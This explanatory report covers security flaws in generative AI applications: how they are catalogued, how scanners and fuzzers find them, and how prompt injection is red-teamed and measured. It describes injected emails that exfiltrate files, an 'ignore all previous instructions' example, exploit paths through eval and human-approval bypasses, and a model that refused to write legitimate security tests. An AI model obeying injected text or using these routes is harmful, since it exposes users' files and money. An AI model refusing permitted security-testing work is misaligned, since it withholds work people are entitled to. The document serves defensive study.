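# Finding, Disclosing and Designing Out Vulnerabilities in Generative AI Systems: The Guidelines and Their Evidence

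## What counts as a vulnerability in a generative AI system?

Generative AI applications like chatbots and coding assistants combine a generative model, such as a large language model, with prompts, data sources, tools and the software that serves it to users. Like other software, they have vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone violate a system's security policy (its rules about who may read, change or do what). Security researchers and companies' own staff look for these weaknesses, report them to whoever can fix them and usually publish them after a fix. Governments and industry bodies also issue guidelines on security by design, the practice of building products in which whole classes of attack fail by default. Most of these practices were developed for conventional software and only partly fit generative AI, because its models take instructions in ordinary language, from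 text that anyone may have written.

### The parts of an application

A hypothetical email assistant can search a user's files and send messages on the user's behalf. It is built around a model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of text, not from rules that a programmer wrote.

The ordinary code around the model puts the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, ahead of every conversation. It also retrieves data relevant to the user's request, such as emails or documents, and adds it to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

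The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message itself. To use a tool, it writes a request that names the tool and gives the details, such as a file search for "March invoice". The surrounding code recognises the request, runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. An application that can act through tools in this way is an agent.

The remaining part is the serving software, which consists of the web server, the login system, the database and the program that loads the model file. Many developers also use an orchestration framework, ready-made software that connects models to data, tools and other models.

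### How the email assistant can fail

Some of its weaknesses have little to do with AI. Suppose the file-search tool builds a file's location from whatever name it receives and never checks the result. A request with "../" in the name can then reach another customer's folder. Programmers have known about this mistake, called path traversal, for decades, and can fix it with a few lines of code. The same server might also fail to check whether a caller has permission to use a function, or might load a model file in a format that can run hidden code when opened. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists 17 types in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Of these, 13 occur in all kinds of software and only four are specific to AI, though the list doesn't measure how often each type occurs.

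Prompt injection can succeed even when every line of code works as its programmer intended. For example, an attacker might email a user a message that tells the user's AI assistant to find any file that mentions passwords and send it to a given address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the code includes the attacker's message in the model's input. The model produces a request to search for files and then a request to send a message, and the code carries out both with the user's permissions. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrived in content that the model read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application.

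The model can also fail without anyone attacking another person's data. It might invent a payment deadline when summarising a contract. Or a user might get it to write a fraudulent letter by using a jailbreak, which is input that makes a model produce content its developer has forbidden. Some of these failures are serious, but it is much less clear that they are security failures.

One attack can exploit several of these weaknesses. If the attacker's email tells the model to request a file with "../" in its name, the injection causes the request and the missing check lets it succeed. A developer who repaired only the check would protect other customers' files, but the user's own files would still be exposed.

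### Why models follow text they should only read

A program that queries a database can send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as part of the command. A language model, by contrast, receives the system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved email as one stream of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the system prompt more weight, but this produces only a learned tendency, which nothing in the software enforces.

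MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, includes a worked example. An application asks a model to explain the difference between two catalogue entries by inserting two identifiers from the user into a prepared sentence. An attacker supplies a normal first identifier, then a second one followed by an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a pirate poem about parrots. The model explains the two entries and then writes the poem. MITRE fixes this by accepting only identifiers that consist of "CWE-" followed by digits.

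That works because legitimate input to this application has a rigid form, which email lacks. A request to forward a file is normal in an email, so no simple pattern separates the attacker's sentence from a colleague's, and filters that look for suspicious text can't guarantee they will catch it.

MITRE's second example is a joke-telling agent with a secret token in its system prompt. When a user asks the agent to repeat what it knows about the secret, it may print the token. MITRE first suggests adding instructions that forbid this, which it says significantly reduces the risk. It cautions that a model's output varies from run to run, so nobody can confirm that the behaviour is gone without thorough testing and continued monitoring. It also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which is the only one of these remedies that does not depend on how the model responds.

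### The vocabulary of vulnerabilities

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". In the email example, a leaked file harms confidentiality, an altered file harms integrity, and a crashed server harms availability.

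"Flaw" is a broader term than "vulnerability". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, uses it for conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of any policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not an attacker is involved. The invented payment deadline is therefore a flaw, though hardly a vulnerability. The proposal reserves "incident" for a real event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

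An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. For the path flaw it is a file name with the right dots and slashes, and for prompt injection it may be a paragraph of English. A researcher who tries an exploit on a test account has a proof of concept. A vulnerability counts as exploited in the wild once someone uses it to attack real systems without their owners' permission. The vulnerability is a zero-day if attackers use it on or before the day it is disclosed, and an n-day if they use it afterwards. Customers can often install a fix for an n-day but usually have none for a zero-day.

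CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the international system that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. Authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, assign the identifiers and publish a record for each. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) put the total at 327,000 records. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) catalogues types of weakness. The path flaw in one version of one email assistant would have its own CVE identifier, while path traversal in general is CWE-22. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reported 956 weaknesses in version 5.0 of the catalogue, released on 28 October 2026.

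Severity scores, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), run from 0 to 10. They reflect factors such as whether an attack works over a network, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and how much damage follows. They don't measure whether anyone has exploited the flaw. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a 2026 flaw in an Amazon library of tools for agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a human approves running code. Amazon scored the flaw 9.2, "critical", under CVSS version 4.0 and 8.1, "high", under version 3.1. On the day the record appeared, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) marked the flaw's exploitation status as "none".

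Defenders look for evidence of real attacks in known-exploited catalogues, which are public lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. CISA keeps the best-known one and recommends that organisations use it to decide what to fix first. MITRE notes that every entry in it links to a CVE record. A flaw without a CVE identifier therefore cannot appear in CISA's catalogue, however often attackers use it, so the definition of a vulnerability can affect which flaws organisations fix first.

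### Does the mechanism matter, or only the outcome?

Researchers disagree about whether AI vulnerabilities are a special category. Piao, Woods and Li (2025) set out the two positions in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. One is that they are special, because conventional software runs deterministic instructions that people wrote, whereas a model applies probabilistic rules that it learned from data. Attacks on those rules fall outside the threats that security teams traditionally plan for. The other is that the outcome determines what counts as a vulnerability, so a command that leaks sensitive data has exposed one whether the attacker injected it into a database query or a prompt.

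A flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems, is a good argument for the outcome view. GCVE's *CWE 1427* describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion closed to outsiders. Readers can recognize this as a failure of GitLab's access rules without a theory of language models.

The CVE Program largely takes this view. Under its rules, the organisations that assign identifiers must not base their decision solely on the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence, and should not call something a vulnerability if it has no security impact. Microsoft (2023) had already taken a similar position in classifying AI flaws, where it did not count the ability to inject part of a prompt as a vulnerability in itself. By this test, the pirate poem shows a weakness in the application's design but gives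 the attacker nothing that a security policy protects.

The mechanism still matters when someone has to repair the flaw. The missing path check fails every time and is in a specific place in the code. An injected email might succeed on one attempt in twenty, and a change that stops the tested wording may not stop a paraphrase. It is also harder to settle who owns the flaw and how many flaws there are. The CVE Program tells assigning organisations to consider whether problems can be fixed independently when they count vulnerabilities. That test suits lines of code better than a tendency spread through a model's billions of parameters.

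One proposed answer is to assign vulnerabilities to the application rather than the model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes this position in its title, and in minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, a working group on AI emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This makes sense for the email assistant, since no file leaves the company until ordinary code runs the tool. But the model also matters, because MITRE lists training among the points at which the weakness can enter a product, and it advises developers to test again whenever they use a new model or update an existing one's parameters. So an application could become easier to attack without any change to its own code.

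The outcome test is hardest to apply to jailbreaks and invented facts because it requires a violated policy, and the policy for generated text is often unwritten or disputed. Everyone agrees that one customer should not read another's files, but there is no similar agreement on whether a product's security is breached when it writes a fraudulent letter at the user's request. Piao and colleagues found that AI vendors accept reports of data leaks far more consistently than reports of jailbreaks.

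### CWE-1427 and the catalogue's answer

The CWE Program first added prompt injection to its catalogue only as an example under CWE-77, command injection, in an announcement that also introduced an entry on failing to check a model's output. CWE-77 covers programs that build a command from outside input and fail to neutralise the parts that could change its meaning. Prompt injection got its own entry in the next version of the catalogue. A researcher at the security company Praetorian had submitted the entry in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It remains a child of CWE-77.

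The current wording appears in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a copy of the entry kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. It describes a product that builds prompts from external data, where "the way these prompts are constructed causes the LLM to fail to distinguish" user input from the developer's directives. This definition places the fault in how the product assembles prompts and treats the model's failure to tell the two apart as the result. Four later revisions, the latest in October 2026, changed references, examples and relationships but did not change the definition.

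MITRE gave its reasoning in an April 2026 note to its list of AI weaknesses. It argued that the distinction between control and data may be less fundamental than AI researchers suppose, because the catalogue describes insecure behaviour whether it comes from design, code, configuration or learned data. That is close to the outcome view. But the separate entry gives the opposing view some support, since developers need different advice for prompts than for database queries. MITRE also acknowledged that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit.

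The difficulty shows in how people apply the label CWE-1427. MITRE warns that a different entry might be needed for jailbreaks, or where the root cause is a prompt built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. The malicious message to the email assistant could therefore belong under a different entry. Yet GCVE lists CWE-1427 as the only weakness type for MoviePilot, a media-management program whose agent could run an attacker's commands after reading a malicious web page, which is indirect prompt injection. For a flaw in the coding agent DeepSeek-Reasonix, the assigning organisation chose both CWE-1427 and an older entry on mixing untrusted data with trusted data.

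In mid-November 2026 CIRCL listed 29 CVE records under CWE-1427. This is an incomplete count of known prompt injection vulnerabilities, because the entry is only two years old, assigning organisations can choose other types for the same attack, and some flaws have no CVE record. Some of the listed records also involve conventional programming errors. The Amazon flaw, for example, is labelled as prompt injection, but the attack depended on one tool passing along a setting that switched off another tool's request for human approval. A programmer could correct that without changing the model.

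## How are flaws in the software around the model found?

Researchers look for programming errors like the one in Amazon's library by analysing the code without running it, or by running it on many inputs and watching what happens. Both methods are much older than generative AI, and most recorded flaws in AI software don't involve a model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers reviewed them by hand and judged only 116 to be related to language models. The attack had to pass through a model in just 41, although the team left out cases with too little evidence to decide.

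In 20 of those 41, the program ran code or an expression that the model had written. Seven more involved database queries written by the model, and another seven involved the model's choice of a tool or of the details sent to one. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covered 295 security advisories on GitHub and found mostly familiar weaknesses, led by code injection, command injection and the unsafe loading of saved data. It found no coding weakness specific to language models. The route by which an attacker's text reaches the faulty code is new, and it causes trouble for the standard tools.

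### A path from a prompt to an unsafe function

Suppose that the hypothetical email assistant also has a calculator for adding up invoices. Its developer took a shortcut, so the calculator passes whatever it receives to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as program code. This works for "120 + 85", but `eval` would also run an expression that deletes files. A request goes through five steps:

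1. The web server receives the user's message.
2. The code adds the message to a prompt and sends it to the model.
3. The model returns the name of a tool and an argument for it, such as "calculator" and "120 + 85".
4. A dispatcher, the code that looks up tools by name, calls the calculator.
5. The calculator passes the argument to `eval`.

The attacker needs a message that makes the model put program code in the argument.

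### Static analysis and taint tracking

Static analysis examines source code without running it. The simplest tools turn the code into a tree of its parts, such as function calls and conditions, and compare the tree with patterns for known mistakes. Bandit does this for Python and Semgrep for more than 30 languages, according to *Agent Audit* (2026). Either tool could flag the `eval` in step 5. But a rule that matches every `eval` call would also flag harmless calls whose arguments no user can influence.

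In taint tracking, the analyst lists sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and sinks, the functions that are dangerous if that data reaches them. The analyst also lists sanitisers, the checks that make the data safe. The tool marks data from each source as tainted, follows it through assignments and function calls, and reports any path that reaches a sink without passing through a sanitiser. CodeQL, a widely used analysis tool, can do this across many functions.

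In the example, a conventional tracker would follow the user's message into the prompt but could then lose track of it at two points. The first is the model, whose output Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL do not treat as a source of tainted data, according to *Agent Audit*. The second is the dispatcher, which picks a function by a name that exists only when the program runs, so the code contains no fixed link to the calculator.

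The tracker could treat a model's output as tainted whenever its input is, but Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACaM* that this breaks legitimate flows and still misses real problems. Tracking could instead start at the calculator's input, on the assumption that the model might put anything there. The path to `eval` is then short and easy to find, but finding it doesn't prove that a user can get the model to send something harmful.

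*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much conventional tools miss in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer with access to its files, browser and stored passwords. Of 217 published OpenClaw flaws, the commercial version of Semgrep found 21.7% and CodeQL's extended security checks found 13.8%. The researchers also used 229 earlier OpenClaw flaws to write rules for agent software. With these rules, Semgrep found 66.8% of the 217 flaws and CodeQL found 75.1%.

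The team collected the 217 test cases after finishing the rules, so it could not have fitted the rules to them. But the test cases came from the same project as the cases used to write the rules, and the rules might work less well on agents written by other people. The rules also raised many alarms on OpenClaw-style code that nobody had yet reported as faulty, and people would have to sort through these alarms by hand.

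### LLMSmith

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, an early tool for finding remote code execution flaws in AI software. These flaws let an attacker run their own code on someone else's server. LLMSmith starts at a dangerous function such as `eval` and traces the chain of calls backwards until it reaches a function meant for application developers. To save time, it does not track data along this chain, and the researchers checked by hand whether a user could control what reached the dangerous function.

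LLMSmith found 51 chains in 11 frameworks, including LangChain and Langflow. Of these, 44 allowed arbitrary code execution, a false positive rate of 13.7%. Some false positives occurred because users could not control the final argument, and others because the framework ran generated code in an isolated container, where it could not reach the host's data. The work uncovered 20 vulnerabilities, of which the frameworks' developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVE identifiers.

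LLMSmith would find the calculator's `eval`, but it might not trace calls past the dispatcher, because it needs special rules for indirect function calls. In the researchers' own test, it handled six of eight such calls.

### Fuzzing through a model

Fuzzing runs the program instead of reading its code. A fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, and makes small changes to them. It tracks which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that get furthest and changes those again. A directed fuzzer tries to reach a particular line of code. *PBFuzz* (2025), a paper on conventional software, divides this task into reaching the target line with an input and triggering the flaw there.

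Traditional fuzzers change individual bits and bytes. If the email assistant received the resulting gibberish, the model would probably ask the user to rephrase instead of running the calculator. AgentFuzz, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, therefore changes the meaning of a request. It first uses static analysis to find sinks and the code that leads to them. A language model then reads the names of the functions in that code and writes a suitable request, which in the example might ask for the total of some invoices.

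AgentFuzz then sends the request and scores it by how near the program came to the sink and how well the request matched the tool's purpose. It rewrites the request if the agent chose the wrong tool, and changes the argument if the agent chose the right tool but some condition blocked the path. Once the path is open, AgentFuzz inserts harmless code that prints a number, and a monitor checks whether that code reaches the sink. This would probably catch the calculator flaw, because the dispatcher runs during the test, so the fuzzer doesn't have to predict what it will do.

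The researchers used AgentFuzz to test 20 popular open-source agents that offered web access and together contained 828 calls to potentially dangerous functions. It reported 34 flaws in 14 agents, and manual checks found no false positives. The paper's main count is 23 CVE identifiers, though one passage gives 27. The researchers exploited all 34 flaws, but for 14 they had to get around the model's refusals or the developer's instructions, and for five they had to escape restrictions on what the generated code could do. Some developers had instructed the model to reject dangerous requests when they could have written a check in code.

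The same team ran LLMSmith on the 20 agents. It found ten of the flaws, missed 25 and raised 332 false alarms. It did far worse than in its own evaluation, perhaps partly because it was designed for frameworks and here had to analyse whole applications. Nine of the misses came from indirect calls like the dispatcher's. It missed the other 16 because its list of dangerous functions had only three entries, which would be easy to fix.

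AgentFuzz's score of 34 out of 35 (97%) may overstate how many flaws it finds, because the 35 known flaws were only those that at least one of the two tools had found. A better check is the researchers' review of 83 randomly chosen calls that AgentFuzz had not reported. Users could not control 78 of these, strict checks protected four, and one was vulnerable. If that rate held for all the unreported calls, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws and found a little under 80% of the total. One vulnerable call is too few for a firm estimate, but the true share could be well below 97%.

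The missed flaw was in the coding agent Devika, which stored the attacker's text during one exchange and used it unsafely in the next. AgentFuzz could not follow an attack across two messages, so it missed the flaw. Other fuzzers have since extended the approach to different kinds of flaw. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, which looks for requests that make an agent use up its resources. AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 agents, and 15 of the flaws received CVE identifiers.

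### Tool servers and chains of tools

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside software. An MCP server offers tools, each with a description that the model reads when deciding which to use. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines taint tracking with fuzzing to test these servers. The system looks for paths from a tool's inputs to shell commands, network requests and file operations. It then identifies the tool containing each path and refines a request until an agent triggers a visible effect.

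The researchers ran it on 39,884 public repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws, all confirmed by a working test. So far 67 have CVE identifiers. In a sample of 500 servers, the whole process took about 15 minutes per server.

These tests also showed how a model can hide a flaw. One server took a project number from a web address and used it in a file path without checking that it was a number. When the test supplied something else, the agent "corrected" the address by putting a number back. The unsafe value got through only after the system reworded the request. A tester who gave up after the first attempts would have concluded that the tool was safe.

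Tools that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, describe an agent that, when asked to fix a bug, searches for a patch, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let whoever wrote the file run code on the user's machine. ChainFuzzer works out which tools can pass data to one another and tests the whole sequence. It reproduced 365 flaws in 19 of 20 agent applications, and 302 of the flaws needed more than one tool. Some of these sequences are close to what the agent is meant to do, so developers may not accept all of them as vulnerabilities.

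### Conventional analysis compared with AI scanners

Language models can also read code or probe a server themselves, and two of these studies measured how well this works on AI software. Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two scanners that depend on language models. MCPSafetyScanner uses several AI agents to probe a server from outside, while Cisco's scanner has a model judge the descriptions of the server's tools. They used 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had checked and found free of them.

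| Scanner | Vulnerable servers missed (of 130) | False alarms (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 10 | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 | 56 |
| Cisco's scanner | 95 | 32 |

This comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Its ten misses must therefore be among the other 63, or about one in six of them. The researchers attribute these misses to types of flaw that it doesn't cover, such as SQL injection. The AI scanners' poor results are still informative, since neither scanner traced how data moved through the code. Cisco's scanner tended to flag tools that were powerful but safe, and it could not detect mistakes that the tools' descriptions didn't mention.

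Santra and colleagues got a different ranking. They planted attack paths in real agents and scored how well each method reconstructed them. Static analysis alone scored at most 0.342 on a scale where 1 is best, while the best method that used only a language model scored 0.903. Their own system, ACaM, combined static analysis with a language model and scored 0.980.

According to the researchers, static analysis and language models have different weaknesses. Static analysis can trace data through many steps but cannot determine whether a condition is meant to check a user's permissions. A model can often identify what code is for, but it loses track of long paths and tends to accept a tool's description as accurate. ACaM therefore uses static analysis for the tracing and the model for narrow questions, and the model's answers cannot override the static analysis results.

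Planted paths may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so 0.980 isn't a detection rate for real flaws. On 43 unmodified agents, ACaM found 123 paths to code execution or exposed credentials. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 123 were present in the code, and they built working exploits for ten findings. These results support combining the methods, but a path in the code is weaker evidence than a working attack.

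### What these methods miss

The results of any test that runs a model depend on which model it uses. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues tried 25 pairings of five models, with one model writing and scoring the tests and the other acting as the agent. The best pairing triggered flaws in 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers, compared with 120 in the main test with GPT-5.4. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the test writer, the system found almost nothing because the model refused to write the tests. AgentFuzz used only GPT-4o, with its randomness set to the minimum. Such a test could miss a flaw that appears only with an unusual output or after the developer switches models. Static analysis avoids this problem, but it cannot predict what the model will produce.

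Deployment errors often don't appear in the source code. The email assistant's developer might test the calculator in an isolated container, while a customer installs it on a server with full administrator rights. An attack could do much more damage on the server, even though the code is the same. Sun and colleagues excluded deployment settings and login systems from their search. *Agent Audit* does check MCP configuration files for exposed passwords and keys before deployment, but this helps only if the mistake is in the file and nobody changes the settings later. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found tens of thousands of agent installations exposed online and open to remote code execution.

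Hosted services are even harder to test, because outsiders cannot read the code or attach a monitor to it. ACaM excludes remote components that it cannot inspect. Liu, Deng and colleagues did test public applications from outside, including some whose code they could not see. Because a model may invent a plausible result, they first checked that an application really ran code by asking for calculations that a model cannot do reliably without running it, such as the hash, or digital fingerprint, of a random string. Their attacks succeeded on 17 of 51 applications. The other 34 were not necessarily safe, because an attack can also fail when a filter blocks it, the model responds differently or the application is out of order.

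## How are prompt injection flaws found?

A failed prompt injection is weak evidence that an application is secure, because the same text may work on the next attempt. Testers therefore attack an application many times and measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. They call this work red teaming, after military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy.

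### Setting up a test

The tester first chooses a goal for the attacker and a channel for delivering the attacker's text. For the email assistant, the goal could be to make it send a file to an outside address, and the channel could be the body of an incoming email. The tester then places the attack in an email and gives the assistant an ordinary job that involves reading it, such as summarising the morning's mail.

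Testers should check what the assistant does, because what it says can be misleading. It might say it is sending a file without calling the tool, or send the file and then write a normal summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. Text in a fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checks whether the agent took that action, and a second judge scores whether the final reply reveals the attack.

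Results for one channel may not apply to another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate their policies. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in a newer model, which rarely failed in direct chat but failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. If a tester types attacks into the chat window and none succeed, that is therefore little evidence that the system can resist malicious emails.

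### People, programs and scanners

In manual red teaming, people write the attacks, read the agent's responses and adjust their wording. They can use what they know about a particular application, such as which senders it treats as trustworthy. But the work is slow, and few companies can afford to repeat it after every update.

Dziemian and colleagues list several ways to automate the search for attacks. Gradient-based methods use a model's internal parameters to calculate which changes to the text make the attacker's desired output more likely. Genetic algorithms alter and recombine promising attacks. In iterative refinement, a program rewrites the attack based on the target's responses. Developers can also train an attacker model by rewarding it for successful attacks. The AI security company Gray Swan combines this kind of training with search and ideas from human testers in a tool called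 Shade.

Open-source scanners make basic tests easy to run. NVIDIA's garak sends a model a library of known attacks and flags responses that suggest an attack worked. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for building such tests, including ones where one model attacks another over several turns. Both are useful for repeating the same checks after an update. But a scan of the model alone leaves out the tools, so it can't test whether the email assistant would send the file.

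### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark that tests an agent together with its tools. Its four simulated environments contain invented data such as emails, bank transactions and hotel listings. Each environment has user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

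| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

One banking test pairs a user's request to pay a bill stored in a file with an attacker's goal of sending as much money as possible to another account. The benchmark places the attack where an outsider could plausibly write and where the agent will look during the task. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the environment to see which payments the agent made. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might also fool the judge.

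AgentDojo measures usefulness and security separately:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that refused every request would get a perfect security score but be useless to its user. An agent can also look secure because it is incompetent. In 2024, the researchers found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often accepted the malicious instruction but failed to carry it out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also gives the agent the injection tasks as ordinary requests, to check that it can do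 them. By then the benchmark had grown to over 900 pairs.

The 2024 results are out of date for current models, but they show how much the details of a test matter. The main attack succeeded in 47.7% of pairs against GPT-4o when it addressed the model and the user by their correct names, and in 23.7% when it used the wrong model name. In the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of the text that the agent read, the rate was 92%. One travel task never succeeded because it required the agent to do two unrelated things, book an expensive hotel and send an email containing the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one of them.

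### A public competition

Competitions bring in many more attackers than a company could employ. Gray Swan ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with sponsorship from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It was smaller than the 2025 competition and covered only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, some of which involved coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants could not pick targets by reputation.

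Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate is 3.2% if it counts all attempts, or 12.8% if it counts only the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for judging after seeing the agent's response. The researchers counted all attempts, and their rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

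The researchers describe these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess. But the rates also include beginners' failed attempts, so a skilled attacker with the same access could do better.

### Success rates in 2026

AI companies publish some of their own results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives July results for three kinds of agent. The table shows results with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting.

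| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards: attempts that succeeded | Without safeguards: scenarios beaten | With safeguards: attempts that succeeded | With safeguards: scenarios beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards are separate programs that inspect incoming text and, in the browser test, also block dangerous actions. The results without safeguards measure the model alone, while the results with them are closer to what customers use. In the coding test, Shade was trained against earlier models before it attacked Opus 5, so an attacker who trained directly against Opus 5 might do better.

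Anthropic also compared models from several companies using 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference in testing would not have favoured Claude. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

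OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23%. Astra's 0.21% failure rate is almost the same as the 0.2% for a single attempt on Opus 5 in Anthropic's comparison. But the companies used different attacks and scenarios, so the figures don't show that the models are equally secure. OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in the test, so some of the improvement might be specific to GPT-Red's methods.

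Customers often have even less to compare. According to a 2026 VentureBeat comparison, which predates Opus 5 and Astra, Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, OpenAI published a single score for one channel, and only Anthropic showed how attack success rates grew with repeated attempts.

### What a success rate means

Suppose each attempt to attack the email assistant succeeds independently with probability *p*. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.5%, an attacker who sends 200 emails succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. A tester who makes 200 attempts has about a 37% chance of seeing no success.

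If a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 300 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound, which is approximately three divided by the number of attempts. An attacker who sent 10,000 emails with a 1% success rate would expect about 100 successes.

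Real attempts are usually not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that model after one, 10 and 100 attempts with strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark. The next table compares these figures and Anthropic's with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
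|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula predicts too many successes because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always worked in five scenarios out of 100 and never in the rest, the success rate would be 5% after one attempt and after 1,000. Opus 5's computer-use results come close to this pattern. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one scenario. A customer whose product resembled that scenario would face a much higher risk than 0.54%, and other customers might face almost none.

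This also affects the browser result with safeguards, where no attack succeeded in 1,290 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt would be about 0.2%. Counting the 129 scenarios instead is safer, because the ten attempts within each one are likely to be related. This gives an upper bound of about 2.3% for the share of scenarios that an attacker could beat in ten attempts. Neither bound covers attacks unlike those in the test, which a real attacker will look for.

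### Why test results go out of date

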